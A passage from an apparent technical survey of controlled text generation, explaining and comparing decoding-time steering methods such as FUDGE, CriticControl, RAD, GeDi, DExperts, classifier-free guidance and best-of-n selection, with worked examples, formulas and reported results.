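### Forecasts learned from the wrong text

A classifier trained only on finished texts may give meaningless scores to unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves a version of this for reward models, which learn from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. If the pairs contain only complete responses, the model may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones, because the training loss doesn't depend on those scores. The paper criticises ARGS, a reweighting method that uses such a model. It also counts Reward-Augmented Decoding among the methods that use one, although that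 method's training loss covers every prefix.

Giving prefixes the label of the finished text solves this problem, but the classifier can still learn from text unlike the base model's. The exactness argument requires a forecast of how the *base model* would continue, while a classifier trained on people's restaurant reviews learns how people tend to continue after "The soup was cold". Yang and Klein met this requirement fairly well for couplets and topics, where they trained on GPT-2's own output. For formality, they trained on sentences written by people, and the classifier had no access to the Spanish original.

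Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, made the base model's own output the standard source of training data. In their method, CriticControl, the unchanged base model completes a prompt and a reward model rates the finished text. A small network called the critic then learns to predict that rating from each prefix. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a critic estimates how well things will turn out from the current position. Training reduces the error

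$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{1:t+1}) - V(x_{1:t})$$

Here $r_t$ is zero until the text ends, when it equals the reward model's rating, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Each prediction moves towards the prediction one token later, so information about the final rating spreads back to earlier prefixes. With $\gamma = 1$, this is a way to learn from samples a $V$ that satisfies the averaging equation.

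During generation, CriticControl multiplies the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens by $V(x_{1:i}) / V(x_{1:i-1})$, the same ratio as in the exactness argument. In the soup example, the factors would be about 0.6 for "cold", 1.5 for "hot", 0.15 for "bland" and 2.8 for "delicious". Dividing by $V(x_{1:i-1})$ keeps these tokens on the same scale as the remaining tokens, which the program leaves unadjusted.

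CriticControl does not completely remove the mismatch. For topic control, Kim and colleagues generated the training texts at a temperature of 2, which halves the logits and makes unlikely words more common. This gives the critic more varied training text, but it also trains the critic to make forecasts for a more erratic model than the one it later steers.

CriticControl's reported topic success rate was 89%, against 78% for FUDGE and 45% for PPLM. Kim and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from Yang and Klein's study, which had different annotators. In a direct comparison, annotators found CriticControl's text more relevant to the topic in 53% of pairs and FUDGE's in 32%. They found CriticControl's text more fluent in 46% of pairs and FUDGE's in 34%. CriticControl always chose the most probable token after reweighting, with a penalty for repetition, while FUDGE sampled. Always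 choosing the most probable token tends to lower perplexity by itself, so the large difference in perplexity (17.2 for CriticControl against 69.1 for FUDGE) is hard to interpret.

The reward model could score relevance to any topic, so Kim and colleagues also tried topics they had not trained the critic on, such as food and games. The success rate was 73%.

CriticControl's steering toward positive sentiment had a much larger effect on classifier ratings than on human judgments. When the models continued openings taken from film reviews, a classifier rated 90% of CriticControl's texts positive, compared with 57% of the unsteered model's. Human annotators found CriticControl's text more positive in 41% of pairs and the unsteered text more positive in 36%. The reward model and the classifier used for evaluation were both DistilBERT networks fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews, so some of the apparent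 control may come from features that raise such classifiers' scores but that people do not notice.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible completion. Training pushes the score of each prefix towards that of its best next token, whereas the equation for $V$ takes a weighted average over all next tokens. This suits finding one highly rated text, but reweighting by these scores no longer samples from $p(x \mid a)$. "The soup was bland" could get a high score because a highly rated continuation is possible, even if the base model would hardly ever write one.

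### Control at the wrong position

Reweighting methods normally apply the same control strength at every token. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the loss of fluency to this uniform strength. In its example, PPLM steers a passage about potatoes towards the military. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2 would likely continue with crops or food, but PPLM at high strength writes "war weapons" and soon just repeats "war".

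Their add-on, CAT-PAW, multiplies the control strength by a factor $f$ that changes from token to token. The simpler version adds up the probability that the base model gives to a list of attribute words $W$ and divides by a threshold $\tau$:

$$f = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} p(x_i = w \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

With a threshold of 0.01, a total probability of 0.02 would double the strength, and 0.001 would cut it to a tenth. A second version trains a small attention layer to predict whether the next token is relevant to the attribute. In the potato passage, CAT-PAW let GPT-2 write about "major crops" before steering it to the British navy in the next sentence.

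An accurate forecast at strength 1 would rarely need this correction. When the next word has little effect on the attribute, all candidates get similar forecasts, so reweighting barely changes their probabilities after renormalisation. High strengths and crude scorers cause the problem by magnifying small or meaningless differences between candidates.

Gu and colleagues varied the strength and measured how much perplexity rose for each unit of additional control. For positive sentiment with FUDGE, this slope fell from 72.5 to 35.7 with the trained version and to 17.7 with the word list. At the best settings, the word list raised positive sentiment from 52.3% to 58.4% at almost the same perplexity. The slope also fell for all six topics tested with FUDGE.

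The tests were narrow, however. For sentiment, Gu and colleagues used only two openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", with 50 passages each. One steered passage has the dog die "in a beautiful, easy-going way that my children will cherish", which is positive but makes little sense. For topics, they measured control by counting words from the topic list, and CAT-PAW steers more strongly when those same words are likely. Human ratings of how relevant FUDGE's text was to the military topic rose only from 49.6% to 51.9%.

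CAT-PAW also did poorly when Lorandi and Belz tested it under the same conditions as other methods. It averaged 61.1% for sentiment and 62.0% for topic, below PPLM on both. Lorandi and Belz did not test FUDGE.

Researchers are still working on ways to adjust the strength during generation. *ECO Decoding* (2025) does this for dialogue using entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

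### The cost of scoring candidates

FUDGE scores only 200 candidates per step because scoring GPT-2's whole vocabulary would take about 250 times as many classifier evaluations. A token outside the top 200 therefore can't be chosen, however good its forecast. If the program in the soup example kept only three candidates, "delicious" would be dropped and "hot" would get a probability of 0.63.

Truncation seems to do little harm when steering towards a topic. Yang and Klein found 0.54 hidden words per passage with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. Many different words can lead towards a topic, so the top candidates usually include a suitable one. Truncation probably does more harm when few words qualify, as at the end of a rhyming line.

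Reprocessing the prefix can take even more computation. Some scorers process text in both directions, so a new word at the end changes their internal representation of every earlier word, and they have to reprocess the whole text for each candidate. FUDGE's topic classifier was a small network of this kind.

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), by Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel, scores candidate tokens with a GPT-2 small model fine-tuned to output a rating between 0 and 1. The scorer reads only from left to right, so adding a token doesn't change the representations of earlier ones. RAD caches those representations and processes just one new token per candidate at each step. For $k$ candidates and $m$ generated tokens, this reduces the work from the order of $km^2$ to $km$. With 20 candidates and 50 generated tokens, the scorer processes 1,000 tokens instead of 25,500.

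RAD's training loss compares the rating $r_t$ at every prefix with the finished text's label $\hat r$:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

The factor $t$ makes an error after 20 tokens count 20 times as much as an error after one token, because the first few words reveal little about the attribute.

RAD combines the ratings $\rho$ with the logits $z$ of the top candidates through $\mathrm{softmax}(z + \beta\rho)$. This multiplies each probability by $e^{\beta\rho}$, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it by the forecast itself, so even with a perfect scorer RAD would not sample from $p(x \mid a)$. The relative weight of two candidates depends on the difference between their ratings, not the ratio as in FUDGE. In the soup example, $\beta = 10$, the weakest setting in the GPT-2 experiments, would give "delicious" a probability of about 0.97.

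As a tool for strong control, it works well by automatic measures. Deng and Raffel steered GPT-2 large towards positive sentiment after 2,500 negative openings, with 25 continuations each:

| Setting | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| PPLM | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| Quark (fine-tuned with feedback) | 46.6% | 14.5 |
| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 30 | 43.9% | 16.7 |
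| RAD, 20 candidates, β = 60 | 53.2% | 25.1 |
| RAD, 50 candidates, β = 30 | 52.3% | 25.0 |
| RAD, 50 candidates, β = 60 | 63.6% | 39.2 |

Pools of 20 and 50 candidates gave nearly the same result at a perplexity of about 25. Steering toward negative sentiment benefited more from the larger pool. After positive openings, 44.8% of continuations stayed positive with 20 candidates and 36.2% with 50, at similar perplexities. The classifier that measured sentiment was not fully independent of RAD, because it had been fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of labelled film-review sentences that was also part of RAD's training data.

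The relative cost depends mostly on the size of the base model. Scoring 20 candidates with GPT-2 small takes 3.4 billion arithmetic operations per generated token:

| Base model | Alone, billions of operations per token | With RAD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 1.42 | 4.81 | 3.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 12.89 | 16.29 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA 65B | 128.85 | 132.25 | 1.03 |

The scorer adds little computation when the base model is large, although the program must also store a cache for each candidate. A more serious problem is that GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into different tokens, so the scorer can receive a sentence split in an unfamiliar way and give it a distorted rating. Deng and Raffel suspect that this explains RAD's weaker results on LLaMA and suggest using a small model from the same family as the base model for the scorer.

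Other methods rate all candidates in a single pass. Director, a 2022 method that ECO Decoding describes, gives the language model a second output layer that produces an attribute probability for every token in the vocabulary. It needs no separate scorer, but the classifier has to be part of the model.

RAD-Q, from *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), keeps the scorer separate. It computes one vector $h(x)$ of length $d$ for the prefix and combines it with a stored vector $e(v)$ for each candidate token:

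$$\hat r(v \mid x) = h(x)^{\top} w + h(x)^{\top} W e(v)$$

Each attribute has its own learned vector $w$ and matrix $W$. The first term is the same for all candidates and cancels in RAD's softmax, so only the second term affects which token is chosen. By the same count as above, running GPT-2 small once instead of 20 times would reduce the extra computation on GPT-2 large from about 240% to about 12%.

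The saving limits which patterns of ratings the scorer can represent. In a table of RAD-Q's ratings, with a row for every prefix and a column for every token, the rank is at most $d$, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same $d$ or fewer basic patterns. This limit seems to matter little in practice. When the researchers trained RAD-Q to imitate the more flexible scorer, it matched that scorer's performance on two standard benchmarks.

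### Forecasts on newer models

Recent work mostly uses FUDGE to control attributes that a plain instruction may describe too vaguely. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) uses it to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language. Glandorf and colleagues (2025) use it to make a Llama model produce particular grammatical constructions in conversation. They train a forecasting classifier for each grammar skill and also combine this steering with fine-tuning.

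*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) contrasts FUDGE with Sequential Monte Carlo, which follows many drafts at once. FUDGE commits to each token as it generates it, so it can't undo a choice based on a poor forecast. Sequential Monte Carlo generates a set of partial drafts, called particles, and weights each one by an estimate of how promising it is. It periodically resamples the set, duplicating promising drafts and dropping weak ones. In this paper, the estimates come from short Python programs that check the grammar, so they need no labelled examples.

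*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) applies two forecasts to a large language model at once. One rewards features that attract readers, such as curiosity or emotion, and the other penalises clickbait. The training data paired neutral Reuters headlines with exaggerated versions written by GPT-4o-mini. As in FUDGE, every prefix received the label of its full headline, and short prefixes were given less weight.

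On held-out headlines of the same kind, the clickbait scorer had an AUROC above 0.99, meaning it rated a random clickbait headline above a random neutral one more than 99% of the time. But all the neutral headlines came from Reuters and all the clickbait came from GPT-4o-mini, so the scorer could have done well by recognising machine-written text. That would not help during generation, when every candidate is machine-written.

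The penalty is also mild. Aperstein and colleagues subtract the clickbait score from the log probability with a coefficient of 1, so a candidate with a clickbait score of 1 keeps 37% of the weight it would have with a score of zero. They judge the controlled headlines more restrained from examples rather than measurements, and the examples are mixed. For instance, the system with clickbait control turned "Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling" into "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck".

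## Pairs of language models used as classifiers

A separate classifier like FUDGE's must score each candidate word individually, but two language models, one for text with the attribute and one for text without it, can score the whole vocabulary in one pass each. If "delicious" is 19 times as likely to come next in a positive review as in a negative one, the word is evidence of positive sentiment, and the ratio measures the strength of that evidence.

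### GeDi: Bayes' rule at every token

Krause and colleagues turned such ratios into a classifier called GeDi, short for generative discriminator. Its scorer is a single extra network that serves as both models. In training, every labelled text starts with a control code, a marker that names its class, so the network learns what text of each class looks like. GeDi generates a token like this:

1. The base model computes its next-token probabilities from the prefix.
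2. The scorer reads the prefix twice, once after the code for the attribute $a$ and once after the code for its opposite $\bar a$.
3. For every token in the vocabulary, the program applies Bayes' rule to the two results:

$$p(a \mid x_{1:i}) = \frac{p(a)\, p(x_{1:i} \mid a)}{p(a)\, p(x_{1:i} \mid a) + p(\bar a)\, p(x_{1:i} \mid \bar a)}$$

4. The program multiplies the base model's probabilities by $p(a \mid x_{1:i})^{\omega}$, removes tokens with low class probabilities, renormalises and draws the next token.

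Each $p(x_{1:i} \mid a)$ is a running product of the scorer's token probabilities, so each candidate token adds only one factor. If the class models were perfect, the result would match the prediction FUDGE's classifier is trained to make, because the probability of an opening among positive reviews already sums over every way those reviews continue.

Real models make small errors, and a product accumulates them. If each token favours one class by a ratio of only 1.1, the odds after 100 tokens are about 14,000 to 1, and no single word can change the verdict. GeDi therefore normalises by length:

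$$p(a \mid x_{1:i}) = \frac{p(a)\, p(x_{1:i} \mid a)^{s/i}}{\sum_{c \in \{a, \bar a\}} p(c)\, p(x_{1:i} \mid c)^{s/i}}$$

Here $s$ is a learned scale. The odds now depend on the average evidence per token, so they stay moderate in long texts, but each new word counts for less. With $s = 1$ and even odds so far, a word with a ratio of 19 at position 20 raises the class probability only from 0.50 to 0.54. This helps explain why the recommended $\omega$ is as high as 30, which turns that 7% increase into a factor of about eight. Like strengths above 1, length normalisation has no basis in Bayes' rule.

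The filter in step 4 ranks the tokens by class probability and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total probability in the steered distribution reaches a set level. It also keeps any other token whose class probability exceeds a threshold.

Krause and colleagues reported that GeDi generates text more than 30 times faster than PPLM. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured a larger gap on GPT-2 large. Generating up to 20 tokens took 0.28 seconds with GeDi and 25.4 seconds with PPLM, compared with 0.09 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

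### DExperts: adding the difference of two models

Liu and colleagues' own method omits the classification step. They fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on text with the attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. At each token, the program adds the difference between their logits, $z^+$ and $z^-$, to the base model's logits $z$:

$$\tilde p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) \left(\frac{p^+(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}{p^-(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

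The control strength $\alpha$ was 3.2 for sentiment. Before adding the difference, the program discards all tokens outside the base model's nucleus, the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Each sentiment expert was trained on fewer than 5,000 film reviews, which took about half a minute for GPT-2 small and just over three minutes for GPT-2 large.

The soup example from the previous section shows how the two methods differ. The prefix is again "The soup was", the numbers are invented, and both strengths are 1. The example leaves out length normalisation and filtering, and assumes that the prefix favours neither class:

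| Next word | Base model | Positive model | Negative model | Class probability | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| hot | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| bland | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

GeDi multiplies the base probabilities of "delicious" and "hot" by 0.95 and 0.50, so "hot" remains more likely. DExperts multiplies the same probabilities by 19 and 1. In effect, GeDi uses the probability of the class, which can't exceed 1, while DExperts uses its odds, which have no upper limit. GeDi's filter, set to a share of 80%, would then remove "bland".

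GeDi also takes the sentiment of the earlier text into account. If the odds that the prefix was positive were 99 to 1, every candidate would have a class probability above 0.9, and the probability of "delicious" would stay at about 0.10, as in the base model. If the odds were 99 to 1 against, it would rise to 0.79. DExperts would give it 0.82 in both cases, provided the experts' next-word probabilities stayed the same. GeDi therefore steers less once a text clearly has the attribute, while DExperts steers equally strongly at every token. Length normalisation reduces this difference because it keeps the odds closer to even.

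### Sentiment and topic results

Liu and colleagues tested sentiment on openings taken from web pages, with 25 continuations each. GPT-2 large continued the neutral openings positively about half the time and the negative ones never. An automatic classifier measured how often steering towards positive sentiment worked:

| Method | Positive, neutral openings | Positive, negative openings | Perplexity |
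|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.0 |
| DExperts, small experts | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.1 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

The positive expert alone did best on negative openings, but it tended to turn every text into one about films. DExperts trains both experts on film reviews, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share and leaves mostly sentiment. The anti-expert-only version uses the base model as the expert and loses this cancellation. It hardly worked on negative openings, which suggests that moving away from negative text is not enough to make a text positive.

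Steering towards negative sentiment was easier. After positive openings, 36.0% of continuations stayed positive with DExperts and 39.6% with GeDi. Human annotators also found the two methods similarly effective, but rated GeDi's text much lower for fluency and relevance to the opening. Part of GeDi's higher perplexity may come from its repetition penalty, which makes text less predictable. The automatic classifier and DExperts were trained on the same collection of film reviews. GeDi's scorer was trained on a different collection, but retraining it on DExperts' data slightly lowered its sentiment control.

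Liu and colleagues did not test topics, which have no natural opposite on which to train an anti-expert. Krause and colleagues created an opposite by pairing each news text with a topic name and the code "true" or "false", so a sports report could appear as true for sport and false for business. They trained GeDi's scorer on world news, sport, business and science. Because the topic name is an ordinary word, a user can replace it with a new one, and GeDi could steer towards topics absent from its training labels. Neither a FUDGE-style sentiment classifier nor a pair of DExperts models can do this.

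### One model under two prompts

If a language model can follow a description of an attribute, it can take the place of both models in the pair without further training. The program runs it under two prompts and compares the probabilities.

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used this to avoid unwanted text. Their method runs the model once on the ordinary prefix and once with an added sentence stating that the text contains, for example, insults. If the added sentence makes a word more likely, the program reduces that word's ordinary probability:

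$$\tilde p(w) \;\propto\; p(w)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}, \qquad \Delta(w) = \min\big(0,\; p(w) - p_{\text{bad}}(w)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 50$, a word whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.12 under the bad prompt keeps less than 1% of its weight. A word that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 keeps 96%, even though its probability grew tenfold. The method uses differences instead of ratios, so it mostly affects words with a real chance of appearing. It also never increases the weight of a word that becomes less likely under the bad prompt.

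*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) again uses a probability ratio, comparing the model's logits with and without an added prefix. It multiplies the difference by a positive number to strengthen the attribute or a negative number to suppress it. On the main measures of toxicity, gender bias and sentiment, it outperformed both ordinary prompting and a method with an auxiliary expert model by at least 12% in relative terms.

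Classifier-free guidance uses nearly the same formula but came from image generation. Image models had relied on a separate classifier to make a picture match its caption, until researchers replaced the classifier with the image model itself. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied this to text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text $w$ belongs with a prompt $c$ is proportional to $p(w \mid c) / p(w)$, so a model that can run with and without the prompt is also a classifier for that prompt. At each token, the program computes

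$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w) + \gamma\,\big(\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(w)\big) + \text{constant}$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. The unprompted $p(w)$ can instead be conditioned on a negative prompt, which describes what to move away from.

Sanchez and colleagues tested negative prompts on GPT4All, a chatbot that often failed to follow changes to the developer's general instructions (the system prompt). They contrasted a changed system prompt, such as one asking for a sad response, with the default one. At a strength of 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. Its relevance to the user's question was unchanged at that strength but declined at strengths of 4 and above. The 611 votes covered six strengths, so the 75% figure probably comes from only about 100 votes.

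On standard benchmarks, a guidance strength of 1.5 raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 73.6% to 81.3%, but lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 56.0% to 52.7%. Stronger guidance also makes outputs less varied. On programming problems, a strength of 1.1 raised a small model's success rate with one attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%, which is a drawback for any method that generates many drafts and keeps the best.

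Guidance needs two passes through the model per token, which takes about as much computation as one pass through a model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues compared these two options on nine tasks and found no significant difference on five. Guidance did better on two and the larger model on the other two.

Other methods change what the two prompts contain. Wang and colleagues describe ROSE, which contrasts prompts with opposite instructions to make answers safer. They also describe context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without a source document to make it rely more on the document.

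Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, put many of these methods into one framework. A user writes a formula that adds and subtracts models, prompts and classifiers. At each token, the program looks for the distribution $P$ that minimises $\sum_j \lambda_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_j)$, where $Q_j$ are the distributions in the formula and $\lambda_j$ their weights. If the weights have a positive sum, the solution is

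$$\log P(w) = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \log Q_j(w)}{\sum_j \lambda_j} + \text{constant}$$

DExperts is the case where the base model has weight 1, an expert has weight $\alpha$ and an anti-expert has weight $-\alpha$. Classifier-free guidance is the case where the prompted model has weight $\gamma$ and the unprompted one has weight $1 - \gamma$. The framework also has a "union" operation that takes the larger of two probabilities for each token. Formulas can use it to penalise only the tokens that a toxic prompt makes more likely, much like self-debiasing.

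### Sliders and schedules

Since the strength is a number, an interface can present it as a slider. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a system that turns phrases in a user's prompt, such as "funny" or "in a formal tone", into controls. For each phrase $a$, it compares the next-token probabilities with and without the phrase in the task prompt $P_0$:

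$$F_a(x_i) = \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, P_0, a) - \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, P_0)$$

The program adds $\lambda_a F_a$ to the log probabilities, and the slider sets $\lambda_a$ between 0 and 3. Several phrases can have separate sliders, but each requires another pass through the model. For exact requirements, such as a length of three paragraphs, the system rewrites the prompt instead.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with giving the same model, Qwen3-8B, a written setting such as "formality: 2/7". They used 100 writing prompts and seven intensity levels, and another language model rated the strength of each attribute from 1 to 7. Ideally, each step up in the setting would raise the rating by one point. The contrast raised it by 0.61 on average and the written numbers by 0.32. The automatic ratings agreed only moderately with those of three of the researchers. The test used weights from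 −10 to 10, a much wider range than the slider's, so the 0.61 doesn't directly measure the slider's effect. Control levelled off at a weight of about 3.3, which is why the slider stops at 3.

Twelve participants tried to reproduce target texts with either the sliders or an ordinary chat. On average, their results met 3.61 out of four requirements with the sliders and 3.31 with the chat. This difference reflects the whole slider interface, which also suggested preferences, highlighted affected words and displayed earlier versions.

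A fixed strength may also be wrong for part of the text, as Gu and colleagues argued for classifier-based reweighting. Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, studied this in LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step, guidance contrasts its predictions with and without the prompt. Zhou and Van de Cruys used reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses among 13 strengths as generation proceeds, with a reward only for the finished text. They then averaged its choices into one schedule per task:

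| Task | Success, best fixed strength | Success, learned schedule | Perplexity, fixed | Perplexity, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include ten keywords | 71.4% | 74.6% | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Shorten to 40–80% of length | 76.0% | 92.8% | 301.9 | 205.6 |
| Positive to negative | 99.0% | 99.4% | 184.7 | 145.2 |
| Negative to positive | 32.8% | 40.2% | 137.2 | 110.1 |

The best schedules differed by task. For keywords and length, guidance was strongest in the early and middle steps, when the sentence's structure forms. For sentiment, it started high and declined. Hand-designed schedules that increased over time often improved control but generally raised perplexity, while decreasing ones tended to weaken control and lower perplexity. The learned schedules improved both measures, but their reward combined success with fluency, so training optimised much of what the test measured. Even with a learned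 schedule, most negative sentences did not become positive.

### Where contrasts break down

Adding logits from different models makes sense only if each position in the logit vector stands for the same token in every model. GeDi and DExperts therefore need scorers that share the base model's vocabulary, so a new model family usually requires new scorers. Contrasting two prompts avoids this problem because the same model processes both.

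All these methods also need next-token probabilities, preferably for the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which then returned probabilities for only the top 100 tokens, and toxicity fell to about the same level as with GPT-2. They could reuse their existing experts because GPT-3 split text into the same tokens as GPT-2. Contrasting two prompts through an API is harder because the API returns a separate list of top tokens for each prompt, and the difference can't be computed for a token missing from either list.

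The memory and time a method needs depend on which contrast it uses. Two large experts triple the number of parameters that DExperts must keep in memory, from 0.8 to 2.3 billion, and raise generation time from 0.09 to 0.33 seconds per continuation. Small experts add only a third to the parameters but still double the time. Contrasting two prompts needs no extra weights, but the program runs the full model twice and stores a second cache. For a very large base model, a pair of small experts would take much less computation than two prompts.

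Small experts may also lack information that the base model has. Liu and colleagues tried DExperts on rewriting, giving the original sentence to the base model but only the new one to the experts. Strong negative steering turned a sentence about cats playing with yarn into "I love cats and seeing them play with rotten cereal."

Ratios can also promote strange words. When both models give a word a very low probability, their estimates are mostly noise, but the ratio between them may be huge. Suppose the expert gives a token a probability of $10^{-7}$ and the anti-expert gives it $10^{-9}$. At DExperts' strength of 3.2, the ratio of 100 becomes a factor of about 2.5 million, enough to make a token with a probability of $10^{-8}$ under the base model a serious candidate.

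An example from Sanchez and colleagues shows that the raw difference is a poor guide to which word fits. They gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France" and ranked all tokens by how much the prompt raised their probability. Tokens related to dragons and landmarks often ranked high, but after "flew" the top tokens were fragments such as "ukong" and "skelet". After "Notre", the top five included "Basil" and "Mosque" but not "Dame", presumably because "Dame" is likely with or without the prompt.

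DExperts removes unlikely tokens before applying the contrast, which prevents most such accidents. This filtering can also remove a word needed for steering, as can FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates.

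## Scoring and selecting whole drafts

Reweighting has to score a text one token at a time, often long before the text shows whether it will have the attribute. The alternative is to score a longer passage or a complete draft after the base model writes it. This runs the scorer less often and gives an ordinary classifier the kind of text it was trained on.

### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

If a share $p$ of the base model's drafts has the attribute, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent drafts has it is $1 - (1-p)^n$. If 5% of drafts have the attribute, this chance is about 40% with ten drafts and about 90% with 45. If only 0.1% have it, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 drafts.

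If 5% of drafts have the attribute, rejection sampling takes 20 drafts on average, with no upper limit. Best-of-n generates a fixed number of drafts and always returns one, but with ten drafts and a perfect scorer, the returned draft would lack the attribute about 60% of the time. This is why ranking alone helped in the PPLM paper mainly with attributes that GPT-2 already produced fairly often.

The two methods also differ when ratings are a matter of degree. Rejection sampling sometimes accepts a lower-rated draft, whereas best-of-n always takes the top one. For the three soup sentences from the first section, which the classifier rated 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, this gives:

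| Sentence | Base model | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup came at noon. | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The soup was fine. | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| The soup was a marvel. | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The number of drafts, $n$, works much like a control strength. Best-of-3 comes close to the result of Bayes' rule (0.25, 0.43 and 0.32), and best-of-10 comes close to a strength of 3 (0.01, 0.37 and 0.62). With 100 drafts, no variety remains. A large $n$ also makes it more likely that the selected draft is one the scorer has mistakenly rated too high.

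A short calculation shows how far best-of-n moves from the base model. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's drafts that a given draft beats. For a random draft, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 10$ this is 1.40, and for $n = 1{,}000$ it is only 5.91. The formula is exact if two drafts never tie and an upper bound otherwise. In the soup example, the true divergence for ten drafts is 1.28. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing. This happens with a yes-or-no scorer. If 5% of drafts have the attribute, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 20$, about 3.0.

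*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the base model's drafts instead of the selected ones. That bound is $n - 1 - \ln n$, or 6.7 for ten drafts. It is much larger because the base model commonly writes many texts that best-of-10 almost never returns.

### Choosing one block at a time

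Best-of-n uses as much computation on a draft that goes wrong in its first sentence as on any other. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with a prefix scorer, which predicts the average reward of responses that continue a given prefix, much like CriticControl's critic. The scorer is trained either as in FUDGE or with CD-Q. CD-Q resembles the critic's training, but it moves each prediction towards the average of the scorer's predictions for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It can therefore learn from responses that the base model didn't write.

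When the scorer is used token by token, it multiplies each candidate token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, as in RAD, where $V$ is the predicted reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible trade-off between predicted reward and KL divergence at each token. The guarantee does not extend to the whole text, for much the same reason that FUDGE is not exact at strengths other than 1.

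The blockwise version combines the scorer with best-of-n:

1. The base model samples $n$ continuations of $M$ tokens each.
2. The prefix scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best one.
3. The program repeats this from the new prefix until the response ends.

The KL bound for best-of-n now applies to each block. With six candidates it is 0.96 per block, so a three-block response has a bound of 2.88, nearly the same as the 2.93 for best-of-50. But the base model generates 18 blocks instead of 150, and a user can start reading after the first block.

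Mudgal and colleagues tested these methods on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, plotting reward against KL divergence. When the reward was response length, choosing among six blocks at a time matched best-of-50 in length and divergence. At equal divergence, it produced longer responses than three methods that fine-tune the model on the reward (PPO, DPO and IPO). Token-by-token control also produced longer responses than these three, but by a smaller margin.

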